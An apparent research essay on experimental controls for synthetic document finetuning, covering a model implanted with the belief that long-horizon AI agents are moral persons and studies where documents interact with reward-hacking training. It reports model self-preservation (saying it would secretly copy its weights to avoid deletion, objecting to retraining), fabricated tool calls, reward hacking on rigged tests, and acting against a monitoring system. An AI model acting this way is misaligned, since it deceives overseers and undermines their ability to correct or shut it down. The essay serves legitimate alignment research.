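In the welfare interview, the trained model called itself a moral person and said it had grounds to object to retraining. In one run it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion, though it considered it illegitimate to disable a shutdown mechanism. These replies resemble the preferences GPT-4.1 expressed in *Consciousness Cluster*. The Consortium's finding did not cover Qwen, but the model applied it to itself.

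### Faults that look like bad character

The judge's scores can reflect technical faults rather than the model's values. In the mistreatment scenario, the model works by calling tools, for example to read a file or send an email. A model that has become worse at calling tools may describe a call it never made and invent the result. Petri's *Core Concepts* lists separate scores for dangerous behaviour, for intentionally deceiving the user and for hallucinating inputs. An invented result could worsen all three, although only the last measures a technical fault. The original model also invented some information in this scenario, but none of it involved failed tool calls.

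This kind of damage is common after training on documents. *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that some models seem to lose the ability to end a reply and continue with random tokens or document-like text. This affected between 2% and 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b but almost none from Kimi K2.5. Some models also scored lower on standard tests of ability and instruction-following.

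Further evidence comes from *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), which trained Qwen3-32B on documents about how people use AI. In a simulation, the trained models sometimes wrote document-style text or ignored the required answer format. The researchers had given every model, including the original, brief extra training on tool calls before the simulation, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. The personhood experiment included no such tool-call training.

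The judge also penalised the model for holding the implanted belief. In the welfare interview, the model kept citing the Consortium, the auditor objected that no such body existed, and the judge marked the model down for fabrication. This was reasonable from the judge's point of view, but the model was repeating what it had been trained to believe. When pressed, the model alternated between saying it had made the Consortium up and insisting that the Consortium was real. The experimenter suggests telling the auditor and judge about the implant in future audits.

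Petri's auditor also adapts to the model's replies. Once the trained model had called itself a moral person, the auditor could ask whether it would resist retraining or copy itself, and the original model may never have been asked either question. The judge reads every branch of the conversation, including those the auditor abandoned, so one bad answer in any branch can lower the score. Asking both models the same fixed list of questions would give a cleaner comparison.

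With only five trained runs and four original runs, chance could also produce a clean split between the two groups. If training had no effect and no two runs received the same score, all the trained runs would still score higher than all the original runs, or all lower, in 1 comparison out of 63. Petri has more than 35 default measures, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of its documentation. With 35 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one such split would be about 43%. The experimenter's charts show the eight measures with the largest differences, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Petri's measures are also related, so the worse scores across many of them in the welfare interview could come from one habit, such as arguing about the Consortium.

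Five runs can also miss a real change. A model that behaves badly in 20% of conversations has a 33% chance of behaving well in all five. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* adds that scores from an audit with an incoherent scenario reflect noise, so experimenters should check each audit's quality before comparing models.

### What an irrelevant implant would have shown

The experiment compared the trained model with the original model and, for the theft questions, with the original model given the summary in its prompt. The prompted model's sympathy for the AI can't be generic drift from training, so the content of the claim is enough to produce sympathetic answers. But training could have raised the trained model's sympathy in some other way, so this doesn't show that its 38% came from the claim. The experimenter ran out of time and money before auditing the prompted model.

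An irrelevant implant with the same number of documents would have addressed this. For example, 6,903 documents could report that a consortium of museums had reclassified a group of medieval pigments in 2027, and a copy of Qwen could train on them three times with the same settings. If this copy also invented tool calls, the cause would be training on documents, not the belief about personhood. If its sympathy for the AI thief also rose to 38%, the belief would not be needed to explain that result either. The second outcome seems unlikely, but the experiment does not rule it out.

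The auditor would need to interview the pigment model about pigments as well as AI welfare. The model would have no reason to mention its own invented consortium in a conversation about AI, so the judge would have no fabrication to penalise. An interview about pigments would show how much of the bad score comes from defending a source that the auditor knows to be false.

Kumar and colleagues ran several comparisons of this kind on the same base model. Their main documents came in four matched sets, which described the users of AI systems as mostly helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just completing tasks. Two further controls used emotional accounts of good and bad luck that made no general claim about people. One of their tests was a trust game in which the model has $10 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount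 and may return some of it.

| Training documents | Average amount sent |
|---|---|
| None | $3.50 |
| Users mostly help others | $5.50 |
| Users mostly exploit others | $4.10 |
| Good luck | $3.40 |
| Bad luck | $2.50 |

The stories of bad luck changed the amount by $1.00, more than the 60-cent change after documents about exploitative users. Without the luck controls, a researcher might have attributed either change to a belief about people. (The luck models each had one training run, so these differences are rough.)

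The evidence for other results was much stronger. The model trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests. The rate was at most 2% for the original model and the models trained on the other three sets of matched documents, and near zero for the luck models. A difference this large is strong evidence that the content of the documents mattered. The rise from almost zero to 38% on the theft questions might have been equally clear against a control, but the experiment didn't include one for those questions.

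Giving both models the same amount of training would not guarantee equal damage. The bad-luck and good-luck models had trained for the same number of steps. When they had to decide how much fish to catch in a simulated fishery, the bad-luck model answered with long, gloomy stories and often gave no number, while the good-luck model gave only numbers, with no reasoning. If the pigment documents were mostly museum catalogues and the personhood documents mostly policy reports, the two models might lose different skills, and the pigment model could keep its tool use only because of the kind of document it was trained on.

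### What the opposite belief would have shown

Training a copy of Qwen on the opposite finding would keep the Consortium, the agents and the question of personhood the same. This would test whether long discussion of AI interests makes a model more sympathetic to AI systems even when the conclusion is that they are not persons.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* why a single implant can mislead. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its development and trained them on opposite claims about what the model's automated grader rewards. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. The models then chose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

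An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time after learning the reverse. Both rates were well below the rate before training, so testing only the first belief would have suggested that it makes this model more honest. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both document sets made honesty more salient. With a later version, the rates were 87% and 9%, and the 87% was close to the rate before training.

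In the trust game, too, models trained on helpful users and models trained on exploitative users both sent more money than the original model. In the personhood experiment, implanting either finding could likewise have increased sympathy for the AI. If the opposite finding had raised it to 30%, only 8 of the 38 points would depend on the Consortium's conclusion. If sympathy had stayed near zero, that conclusion would be the more likely cause of the increase.

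The theft questions could not show whether believing that AI systems are not moral persons reduces sympathy, because the original model expressed almost none. Experimenters would need cases on which the original model gives mixed answers. Even then, a denial of AI personhood might change the model less than an affirmation, as was probably true of the denial of consciousness with GPT-4.1.

### What added web pages would have shown

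Mixing web pages into the training data reduces stray mentions of an implanted claim. Training another copy of the model on the personhood documents mixed with web pages would therefore test whether the model had just become preoccupied with its training subject. If sympathy for the AI stayed near 38%, preoccupation would be a less likely cause.

Mixing in ordinary web text does not necessarily remove an implanted belief. Kumar and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and replaced 99% of the documents about exploitative users with web text. The model still endorsed the claim about users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. The web-only model is also a useful control for the effects of training a chat model on ordinary pages with no implant.

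However, the mixture might make the belief harder to detect in the workplace scenarios. The Apollo researchers left web pages out of some experiments because their models could state the implanted facts when asked but often failed to use them in tasks. Web pages also contain no tool calls, so they would not necessarily repair tool use.

### A belief or a memory of the documents

Even without these controls, some evidence suggests that the belief affected the model's answers. The clearest changes came in the theft questions and the welfare interview, where AI personhood was directly relevant. There is no obvious reason for generic drift to produce that pattern, and it would not lead a model to cite the Machine Cognition Consortium.

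In another conversation, a user asked whether it was acceptable to delete an annoying language model, and the trained model replied that it generally was. When the user added that this was a "long-horizon agent", the model's reasoning turned to the Consortium's finding and the ethics of deletion. This is consistent with the model believing the claim, because the finding applies only to long-horizon systems. The workplace results may have a similar explanation. For instance, the blackmail scenario displayed the current date, so the model may have inferred that the 2027 report did not yet exist.

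But the same pattern could come from narrow recall. The term "long-horizon" appeared in the summary the documents were based on, so it may cue the model to repeat their wording. In the interview, the model claimed to have goals "not specified in any prompt or reward signal", which closely follows a sentence in the summary. A model could repeat such passages whenever a conversation turned to AI welfare without using the claim to decide other cases.

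In the scenario about deleting another AI, the service had run for a long time, had a persistent memory and had said that it wanted to continue, so it resembled the agents in the report. Yet the trained model behaved much like the original model. The trained model also applied the report's finding to itself, although it had no persistent memory. Both errors are easier to explain if the model associated certain words and topics with the Consortium than if it had learned the criteria for personhood. However, the judge mainly scored misconduct, so a model that openly questioned the deletion and then complied might score the same as one that saw no moral problem. Rereading the transcripts for such objections would help distinguish these cases.

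The effect is not always this limited in Qwen3-32B. In Kumar's fishery, a model trained on documents that described AI users as exploitative overfished and planned to deceive the other players, although the documents were not about fishing. But its private notes echoed the documents' claims about people's main goals, so recall may have played a part there too.

An experimenter could separate belief from recall by varying the "long-horizon" label independently of the facts about the system. One question would describe an agent with a year of memories and its own projects, without using the label or mentioning 2027. Another would apply the label to a system that forgets everything after each conversation. A model should show more concern for the unlabelled agent if it uses the implanted criteria, and more for the labelled system if it recalls the documents by their wording.

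## Documents that link cheating on tasks with consequentialist ethics

The personhood experiment had no trained control arm, but an experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, by Arun Jose and Julian Stastny of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had several. This second experiment measured moral reasoning directly and concerned reward hacking, which means passing a task's tests without doing the task. For example, a model asked for a sorting program might write one that only returns the answers the tests expect.

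Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 synthetic documents (59 million tokens) claiming that AI systems that reward hack, or cheat on tasks, tend to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. They then trained the model to reward hack and checked whether it gave more consequentialist reasons when responding to moral dilemmas. The claim is about AI systems that cheat, so it should affect a model's ethics only if that model cheats.

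One of the documents is a museum label about an invented study that found a correlation of 0.89 between cheating on tasks and consequentialist ethics across 137 models. The label also explains consequentialist views and quotes a model that defends misleading customers on the grounds that it raised their satisfaction scores. A model could therefore have learned consequentialist arguments directly from the documents, without any training in cheating.

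### How MoralLens scores moral reasons

The dilemmas came from MoralLens, the test introduced in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*. It has 640 versions of a story in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model chooses which of two groups of one to five people to save. The people vary in age, gender, social status and fitness. A judge model matches the model's stated reasons to a list of 16, half of them consequentialist and half deontological.

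Suppose a model must choose between saving a boy and saving an elderly man. It could choose the boy because he has more years to live, which is a consequentialist reason, or out of a duty to protect the vulnerable, which is a deontological one. The model could therefore switch from one reason to the other without changing its verdict.

The original study reports a gap, G = c − d, where c is the share of consequentialist reasons and d is the share of deontological ones. Jose and Stastny report c. Since the two shares add up to 1, c = (1 + G)/2, so c changes half as much as the gap. Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of the model Jose and Stastny used, had a gap of −0.12, which means about 44% of its reasons were consequentialist.

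Reasons and verdicts can even move in opposite directions. When models reasoned before deciding, the average gap was 0.05, and they scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 (never saving the larger group) to 1 (always saving it). When they decided first and explained afterwards, their reasons were more consequentialist, with a gap of 0.23, but they saved the larger group less often, scoring 0.64. A rise in consequentialist reasons is therefore weak evidence that a model would decide differently.

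Other kinds of training also affect these reasons. In four models, a common form of training on human preferences changed the gap by between −0.15 and +0.07. Models trained to reason at length had a higher gap than similar conventional models in five of six pairs, by an average of 0.16 across all six, or 8 percentage points in the share. The researchers prompted the two groups differently, which may explain some of this. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. An experiment that includes it needs an arm with the same training but without the documents, to measure the effect of the training alone.

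Two features of the test could hide damage from training. The judge's labels matched human labels well but not perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed and mistaken labels) of 0.82. The original procedure also repeats a question up to ten times until it gets a usable answer, so a model that often fails to answer could look normal unless the experimenter counts the retries.

### Four versions of one model

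Jose and Stastny compared four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which differed in whether they had been trained on the documents and whether they had been trained to reward hack.

| | No reward-hacking training | Reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Original model, the starting point | No meaningful change in consequentialist reasons |
| Documents | No substantial rise | Substantial rise |

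The reward-hacking training used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would tend to fail. The prompt described two ways to cheat, and the model received a reward when its program passed the tests.

If Jose and Stastny had tested only the original model and the model with both kinds of training, they could not have told whether the rise came from copying the arguments in the documents, drift caused by the extra training, or learning to cheat. The model trained only on the documents was given the same arguments, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. It showed no substantial rise, so neither the arguments nor that amount of document training was enough to cause one. The results for the model trained only to reward hack show that learning to cheat was not enough either.

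Each of these arms rules out one kind of training as a sufficient cause. But two small effects could still add up to a larger one. To test for this, an experimenter can calculate the interaction. If Y is the percentage of consequentialist reasons in each arm, then

I = (Y_both − Y_hacking) − (Y_documents − Y_original).

The interaction, I, is the effect of the documents in models that learned to cheat, minus their effect in models that did not. Suppose that the original model gives consequentialist reasons 44% of the time, the document model 49%, the reward-hacking model 50% and the model with both kinds of training 55%. The combined model is 11 points above the original, but I = (55 − 50) − (49 − 44) = 0, so the rise is just the sum of the two separate effects. If the four figures were 44%, 46%, 45% and 65%, I would be 18 points, and most of the rise would depend on the combination. These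 figures are invented, but the results that Jose and Stastny describe resemble the second case.

This conclusion requires comparing multiple arms, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. The calculation also removes any drift that document training or reinforcement learning causes independently of the other.

It can't remove drift that arises only when the model gets the documents and the reward-hacking training one after the other. For example, each might make the model slightly more inclined towards consequentialist reasons. If many answers were already close to changing, the two together could change far more of them than either did alone, even if the model never connected cheating with consequentialism.

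The most natural explanation is still that the model learned the connection from the documents and applied it to itself after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny cite a similar result from *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), in which documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values. Later training in one trait could bring out the other.

This differs from drawing a moral conclusion from a belief. If nobody has free will, that is arguably a reason to punish less. Cheating on programming tests gives a model no reason to care only about outcomes, and the documents only say that the two traits go together. They may have given the model a persona that both cheats and reasons about outcomes, which the reward-hacking training then brought out. This explanation would also require both kinds of training, so comparing the four arms can't show whether the effect came from a belief about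 cheating models or from a persona.

### Documents that defend reward hacking

The ethics experiment was a check on a larger one about emergent misalignment. Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in unrelated situations. Inoculation prompting, which here meant telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, prevented this. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents read beforehand would have the same effect.

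The researchers generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and repair faulty tests. One is an imaginary magazine article from 2035 about how the AI industry learned to value models that find loopholes. After training on these documents, the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, did well on tests of belief depth and approved of its own cheating more than the original model did.

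The model then went through the same reward-hacking training and became more misaligned than models that had not read the documents. The misalignment score was the average of ten measures, eight from Petri's automated conversations and two from workplace scenarios, with higher scores meaning more misalignment. One scenario tested whether the model would act improperly to stop a new system for monitoring it. The table leaves out this scenario because the documents alone had a large effect on the result.

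| | Before reward-hacking training | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | +0.033 |
| Documents defending reward hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 | +0.134 |

The interaction here is 0.134 − 0.033 = 0.101, so reward-hacking training increased misalignment about four times as much in models given the documents as in models not given them. If the documents had worked as intended, the interaction would have been negative.

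Jose and Stastny also trained the document model on a version of the programming problems without the loopholes. Its score rose only from 0.298 to 0.334, compared with 0.432 when the loopholes were present, so most of the increase depended on learning to cheat. They do not describe a similar control for the ethics experiment, so the rise in consequentialist reasons could have come from reinforcement learning on programming problems after training on the documents, whether or not the model cheated.

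The documents also made the model learn to cheat sooner, but Jose and Stastny argue that this didn't give it more training in cheating. Their method compares several attempts at the same problem and updates the model based on the differences in reward. Once every attempt succeeds by cheating, the rewards no longer differ, so extra steps hardly change the model. Misalignment also stopped rising at that point. Two arms with the same number of reinforcement learning steps can therefore receive different amounts of effective training, so an experimenter should check when learning stops in each.

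They explain the contrast between the two experiments by arguing that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. The original model had no strong association between reward hacking and consequentialism, but it probably already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour. Documents that repeatedly discuss reward hacking alongside AI safety might strengthen that association even if they defend reward hacking.

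This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The documents defending reward hacking contained about 200 million tokens, more than three times as many as the ethics documents. One experiment counted the reasons given on dilemmas, while the other scored misconduct. The ethics documents also described the exact change that the experimenters later measured, whereas the reward-hacking documents were meant to prevent a change through a more general claim about good behaviour. A fairer test would use equal amounts of text to create and to reverse the same association.

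### Comparing whole training runs

Reinforcement learning can produce different results from the same data and settings. A hundred answers from one trained model show how that model behaves, but they provide little evidence about what another run would produce. Jose and Stastny therefore reduced each run to a single misalignment score and compared the runs with a permutation test.

Four runs began with the document model and five with the original model. After learning to cheat, the first group scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the second between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents made no difference, any four of the nine scores would have been equally likely to belong to the document group. There are

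9! / (4! × 5!) = 126

ways to choose four scores from nine. For each choice, the test calculates the difference between the average of the four and the average of the other five. It then counts how many of the differences are at least as large as the real one in either direction. Only the real grouping qualified, which gives p = 1/126, or about 0.008.

With this many runs, the test can't produce a smaller p-value, however far apart the groups are. When Jose and Stastny left out the monitoring scenario, the p-value rose to 0.016, or 2 of 126 groupings. Comparing the document models with models given inoculation prompts produced p-values of 0.008 with the scenario and 0.024 without it.

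The test makes it unlikely that variation between reinforcement learning runs produced the difference. It can't show which feature of the document training was responsible, because any drift caused by training on documents, whatever their content, would be present in all four runs. All four runs also started from the same document-trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the document training were repeated.

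The paper's run-level tests cover misalignment but not consequentialist reasons. The ethics experiment would be hard to test fully at the run level. If four runs had both kinds of training and only one model had been trained on the documents alone, there would be five possible groupings, and the p-value could never fall below 0.2. To test the interaction across runs, researchers would need to repeat the document training several times and then train only some of the resulting models to cheat.

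### A rise that dilution did not remove

In the monitoring scenario, the documents defending reward hacking raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from about 0 to about 0.9 before any reward-hacking training. The other measures changed little. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that others have criticised this kind of scenario as unrealistic.

The researchers tested whether the synthetic documents were too concentrated by replacing more of them with ordinary web text. The standard mixture had about 113,000 documents, half of them web text. The first diluted mixture was the same size but 90% web text, which left roughly 11,000 synthetic documents. The second had about 150,000 documents and was 99% web text, which left roughly 1,500. Overall misalignment before reward-hacking training rose slightly with dilution instead of falling, and the monitoring scenario still accounted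 for most of the difference from the original model.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, had found dilution more useful. According to Jose and Stastny, the researchers tried several sets of documents at several dilutions. They chose a set that associated reward hacking with misalignment and diluted it to 1% of the mixture, because at that level the documents did not raise misalignment before reinforcement learning. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they used different models and documents with nearly opposite messages. Together they show that experimenters can't assume synthetic documents are harmless at 1% without testing them.

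Jose and Stastny suggest that the rise in their own models may be inherent to implanting this belief. The dilution results also fit another explanation. If a model trained on 99% web text scores as badly as one trained on 50%, the cause may be something the mixtures share, such as further training of a chat model on ordinary documents. A model trained only on web text would test this, but the study didn't include one.

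It would also help to know how firmly the most diluted model held the belief. Its 1,500 synthetic documents are fewer than Slocum and colleagues usually needed, but they are much longer, at about 3,600 tokens each. The total, about 5 million tokens, was enough for Slocum and colleagues to implant some beliefs. If the model scored badly without acquiring the belief, the belief could not have caused the bad score.

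### Documents on another subject

Both sets of synthetic documents in the study are about reward hacking. The study did not train any model on documents about an unrelated subject, such as cake or medieval pigments, before teaching it to cheat. The lack of this control matters more than usual because the main experiment found a large interaction in the opposite direction from the documents' message. One possible reason is that training on any large set of documents weakens a chat model's earlier safety training, so learning to cheat then changes its behaviour more.

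To test this, researchers could train a model on 56,000 documents about cake and then train it to reward hack. If its misalignment score also rose by about 0.13, the increase after the documents defending reward hacking would not depend on their subject. If it rose by about 0.03, as in the original model, something about the reward-hacking documents would be responsible for the larger increase, but this test would not show whether it was their subject or their claim.

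The same control arm would strengthen the ethics experiment. Documents about cake would not obviously make a cheating model more consequentialist, so the existing result is decent evidence that the documents' content mattered. But other forms of training have shifted models' reasons on MoralLens without any documents about ethics, and nobody has measured the combined effect of reward hacking and training on irrelevant documents.

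Researchers could get a partial answer without new training by giving the MoralLens dilemmas to the models that read the documents defending reward hacking and then learned to cheat. These models had more document training than the ethics models and learned to cheat on the same problems, but their documents were not designed to link cheating with consequentialism. If their reasons stayed the same, a generic interaction would be less likely. If their reasons became more consequentialist, researchers would need the cake arm to tell whether documents on any topic could have this effect or only those about reward hacking.

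Documents making the opposite claim, that models that cheat prefer strict moral rules, would more closely test the effect of the documents' content. For a different question, Hu and colleagues built two opposing sets of documents, one saying that Claude often reward hacks and the other that it never does. The two sets used words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often. They differed in size, at 150 million and 92 million tokens, but tests partway through training showed that most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 59 million tokens, so the extra text probably mattered little.

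Documents meant to discourage cheating can reduce it while making a model reason more about reward. In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents saying that it doesn't. But explicit reasoning about how to obtain reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% with the first set and to 2.2% with the second. The researchers attribute the smaller rise to documents that described following the user's wishes as the best way to obtain reward.

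The ethics experiment could have a similar problem, because documents claiming that cheating models prefer rules would still have to discuss consequentialism.

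## What each control rules out, and a worked design

An experimenter who implants the belief that nobody has free will can compare the trained model with at least six others. Researchers have used most of these comparisons before, but no published study appears to combine them in an experiment on moral judgement. The personhood experiment in *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used only two.

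In the least familiar comparison, the implant is a false belief on the same subject that has no moral bearing. Like the opposite belief, this is a mismatched implant. The documents might claim that a leading journal on free will moved its offices from Oxford to Oslo. They would discuss brains, courts and choices as often as the target documents do, but the false claim would give no reason to punish anyone more or less.

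In the table, ruling out a cause means showing that it is not enough to produce the change by itself.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What it can rule out | How it can mislead | Where researchers have used it or something close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | Starting weights and test questions | A verdict the model already gave before training | It counts every effect of training as an effect of the belief | *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* |
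| Web text only | Amount of further training | Further training on ordinary prose | Web pages lack the synthetic style, the false claim and the single subject, so they may cause a different amount of drift | Kumar and colleagues |
| Irrelevant implant | Amount of training, document types and exposure to a falsehood | Generic drift, genre and falsehood | The model may believe the claim less firmly than the target | The toaster arm of *Consciousness Cluster* |
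| Same-subject implant with no moral bearing | All of the above, plus subject and vocabulary | Frequent mention of brains, courts and choices | The documents may slip in a view about blame | The secure-code arms |
| Opposite implant | Subject, style and kind of claim | Effects that both beliefs would share | Most of the gap may come from the opposite belief | Hu and colleagues; Højmark and colleagues |
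| Prompted belief | The weights | The idea that only a change in weights could produce the new verdicts | The model may be playing a part | *Consciousness Cluster* |

If there is money for only one trained control, the same-subject implant would in principle rule out the most rival causes, but its documents may also convey a view about blame. The irrelevant implant largely avoids that risk but leaves the subject uncontrolled. Web text is a poor substitute for either. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, which describes the probe experiment with the cake claim, reports that training on false facts made the model separate true and false statements less clearly, while training on neutral dialogues did not. If moral verdicts responded in the same way, a web-text control would show no drift, and the experimenter would mistake the effect of learning any falsehood for an effect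 of the belief about free will.

An irrelevant fact may still affect unrelated answers. *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* describes a "priming" effect, in which a model that has learned a new fact applies it inappropriately in unrelated contexts. Such effects may also go unnoticed, as with the educational code models, which looked harmless until the questions resembled their training requests.

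A prompted belief is easy to test, but its effect should not be subtracted from the effect of training. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the most effective one. The prompted models used the fact in related tasks, but often gave it up when challenged. Prompting also changed answers more than training did in both the consciousness and the personhood experiments. If a prompted model gives short sentences, this shows that the claim can lead to lenient verdicts, but not how much of the trained model's leniency came from the claim.

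### What to match

The experimenter sets the number of tokens, distinct documents and training steps in advance, but final loss and belief depth result from the training. A design can therefore match two arms on all five only if the two claims happen to be equally easy to learn and the two sets of documents equally easy to predict.

Matching the training sets on one measure can make them differ on another. If the free-will documents average 1,000 tokens and the cake documents 500, doubling the number of cake documents makes the total tokens equal. But the cake model then trains on twice as many distinct documents and, if each step uses the same number of documents, for twice as many steps. The easiest solution is to generate documents of the same length for both sets.

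Differences in plausibility are harder to deal with. With equal training, the implausible cake belief may stay weaker than the belief about free will. Training the cake model longer could close the gap, but would probably cause more drift.

Matching the final loss has a similar problem. Recipes are formulaic, so a model trained on them could reach a low loss before it has learned the false temperature. Stopping both models at the same loss might leave the cake model with very little training.

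Slocum and colleagues found that models believed a claim more firmly when the documents stated it more directly and agreed more closely with the universe context. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less, and it made no clear difference whether they attributed the claim to famous institutions, invented ones or none. One round of revision strengthened belief, while a second left it the same or slightly weaker. An experimenter could therefore strengthen a weak cake belief by revising the documents while keeping the number of tokens and training steps fixed. However, the cake documents might then be more direct than the free-will ones, which could also affect the model's moral verdicts.

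The arms also need the same adapter rank, which sets how many weights LoRA trains. These experiments usually used rank 64. At rank 1, one pass over 40,000 documents implanted beliefs much less well, but ten passes implanted them strongly. Two models can therefore end up with similar beliefs from the same documents even though one trained for ten times as many steps.

A sensible approach is to give every arm the same inputs rather than vary them to make the losses agree, choose an irrelevant claim about as plausible as the target, and report each arm's final loss and belief depth. If the beliefs still differ in depth, the experimenter can add a second irrelevant arm and train it until its belief is as deep as the target belief. Suppose the irrelevant arm matched for training scores 59 on the punishment dilemmas and the one matched for belief depth scores 58. The choice of what to match then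 changes the estimated effect by only one point.

Dropping target runs in which the model did not adopt the belief would bias the comparison, because a model that learns the claim more readily may also drift further for unrelated reasons.

### A worked example

The following experiment and all its figures are invented. A model answers 100 dilemmas about punishment and 100 unrelated ones that involve no wrongdoing, such as whether a clinic should keep strictly to its waiting list. Each dilemma has a stricter and a milder option, and the model's score on each set is the percentage of answers that choose the stricter one. Before training, the experimenter predicts that training the model to deny free will should lower its punishment score and leave its score on the unrelated dilemmas unchanged.

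| Model | Punishment dilemmas | Unrelated dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 62 | 40 |
| Irrelevant implant (cake) | 59 | 37 |
| Target implant (no free will) | 50 | 36 |

Let P be the punishment score and U the unrelated score. There are three ways to calculate the effect.

Raw shift = P(target) − P(untouched) = 50 − 62 = −12

Drift-corrected shift = P(target) − P(irrelevant) = 50 − 59 = −9

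Difference in differences = [P(target) − P(irrelevant)] − [U(target) − U(irrelevant)] = (50 − 59) − (36 − 37) = −8

The cake model became 3 points more lenient without learning anything about free will, so the free-will belief is not needed to explain a quarter of the raw shift. The difference in differences removes one more point, because the free-will model also scored one point lower than the cake model on the unrelated dilemmas.

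Subtracting that point is right if the free-will documents have a gentle tone that makes the model milder about everything, but if the belief itself affects other moral questions, the subtraction removes part of the effect under study. The political training in *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* showed that such spread is possible. The experimenter should report both figures, because the −9 estimates the whole effect of replacing cake training with free-will training and the −8 estimates the part specific to punishment.

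The unrelated dilemmas can't replace the irrelevant implant. Comparing the target model with the untouched one on both sets gives (50 − 62) − (36 − 40) = −8, which matches the comparison with the cake model only because cake training lowered both scores by 3. If it had lowered the punishment score by 7, to 55, the comparison with the untouched model would still give −8, but the comparison with the cake model would give (50 − 55) − (36 − 37) = −4. Scores on punishment dilemmas may be more sensitive to training of any kind, and only a trained control can show whether they are.

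### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

Suppose the scores for the two trained arms are averages over five training runs each, and that the runs within an arm have a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

√(3²/5 + 3²/5) ≈ 1.9.

With ten runs in two groups, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.31, so the interval is −9 ± 4.4, or −13.4 to −4.6. An effect of zero is unlikely, but the true effect could be half the estimate.

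The interval for the difference in differences depends on whether the two scores rise and fall together from run to run. If they vary independently, each by 3 points, the interval is −8 ± 6.2. If their correlation is 0.8, it narrows to about ±2.8, because subtracting one score from the other cancels most of the variation between runs. Subtracting the score on the unrelated dilemmas improves precision only if the correlation is above 0.5.

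Asking more questions does much less to narrow the interval. Suppose each run gives 2,500 answers to the punishment dilemmas, 25 for each one. Random sampling of answers then adds at most about 1 point of noise to a run's score. If sampling accounts for 1 point of the standard deviation of 3, the rest comes from real differences between the trained models:

3² = 1² + 2.8² (approximately).

With ten times as many answers per run, the interval would shrink only from ±4.4 to about ±4.2, and even unlimited answers would leave it at ±4.1. Doubling the runs to ten per arm would reduce it to ±2.8.

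Treating each answer as a separate piece of evidence would hide this problem. Five runs give 12,500 answers per arm, and ignoring which run each answer came from would give an interval of about ±1.2. With an interval that narrow, roughly half of all comparisons between two arms with no true difference would look significant. The error bars in the main chart of *Shallow Beliefs* are calculated from pooled answers. Jose and Stastny warn that such bars can understate the variation between runs, and an appendix repeats the chart, treating each run as one data point.

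Adding dilemmas does help show whether a result holds beyond those tested. If the implant's effect varies between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points, a set of 100 adds a standard error of 2 points. The interval for punishment dilemmas in general would then be about ±5.6 points. Kaplan's advice to add questions is consistent with this, because it concerned comparisons between particular trained models, not predictions about another training run.

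Each run should repeat as much of the procedure as possible, including writing the documents, because five runs on one set of free-will documents do not show how much the result depends on that set. Slocum and colleagues estimate $80 for one claim, so five independently written sets would cost about $400 per arm. Extra runs are most useful in the irrelevant arm if the experimenter compares several other arms with it. Raising that arm from five runs to nine would narrow the interval for each comparison from ±4.4 to about ±3.6, if the variation stayed the same.

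The ±4.4 also applies only to the cake claim. If three other irrelevant claims gave punishment scores of 62, 57 and 55, the corrected shift would range from −12 to −5, depending on which claim was used as the control. With a limited budget, one run on each of several irrelevant claims may therefore be more informative than many runs on one.

### Testing for no effect

On the unrelated dilemmas, the target and irrelevant arms differ by one point, well within the noise. The belief may still have changed those verdicts, because a noisy experiment can miss a large effect.

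An equivalence test checks whether any effect is too small to matter. Before training, the experimenter chooses the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points. After training, the experimenter runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of 3 points or more and the other to rule out a rise of 3 points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can say that any effect is smaller than 3 points. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3.

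With five runs per arm, the 90% interval for the unrelated dilemmas runs from −4.5 to +2.5, which extends beyond the 3-point margin, so the test fails. It would have passed with a 5-point margin, but the margin has to be chosen before seeing the result. Even a measured difference of zero would have failed, because the interval extends 3.5 points either side of the estimate. If there were truly no difference, the test would pass about 40% of the time with ten runs per arm and about 85% with twenty. Showing that a belief has no effect can therefore take many more runs than showing that it has a large one.

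The experimenter would also need to check that the model held the target belief before concluding that it has no effect on a set of verdicts.

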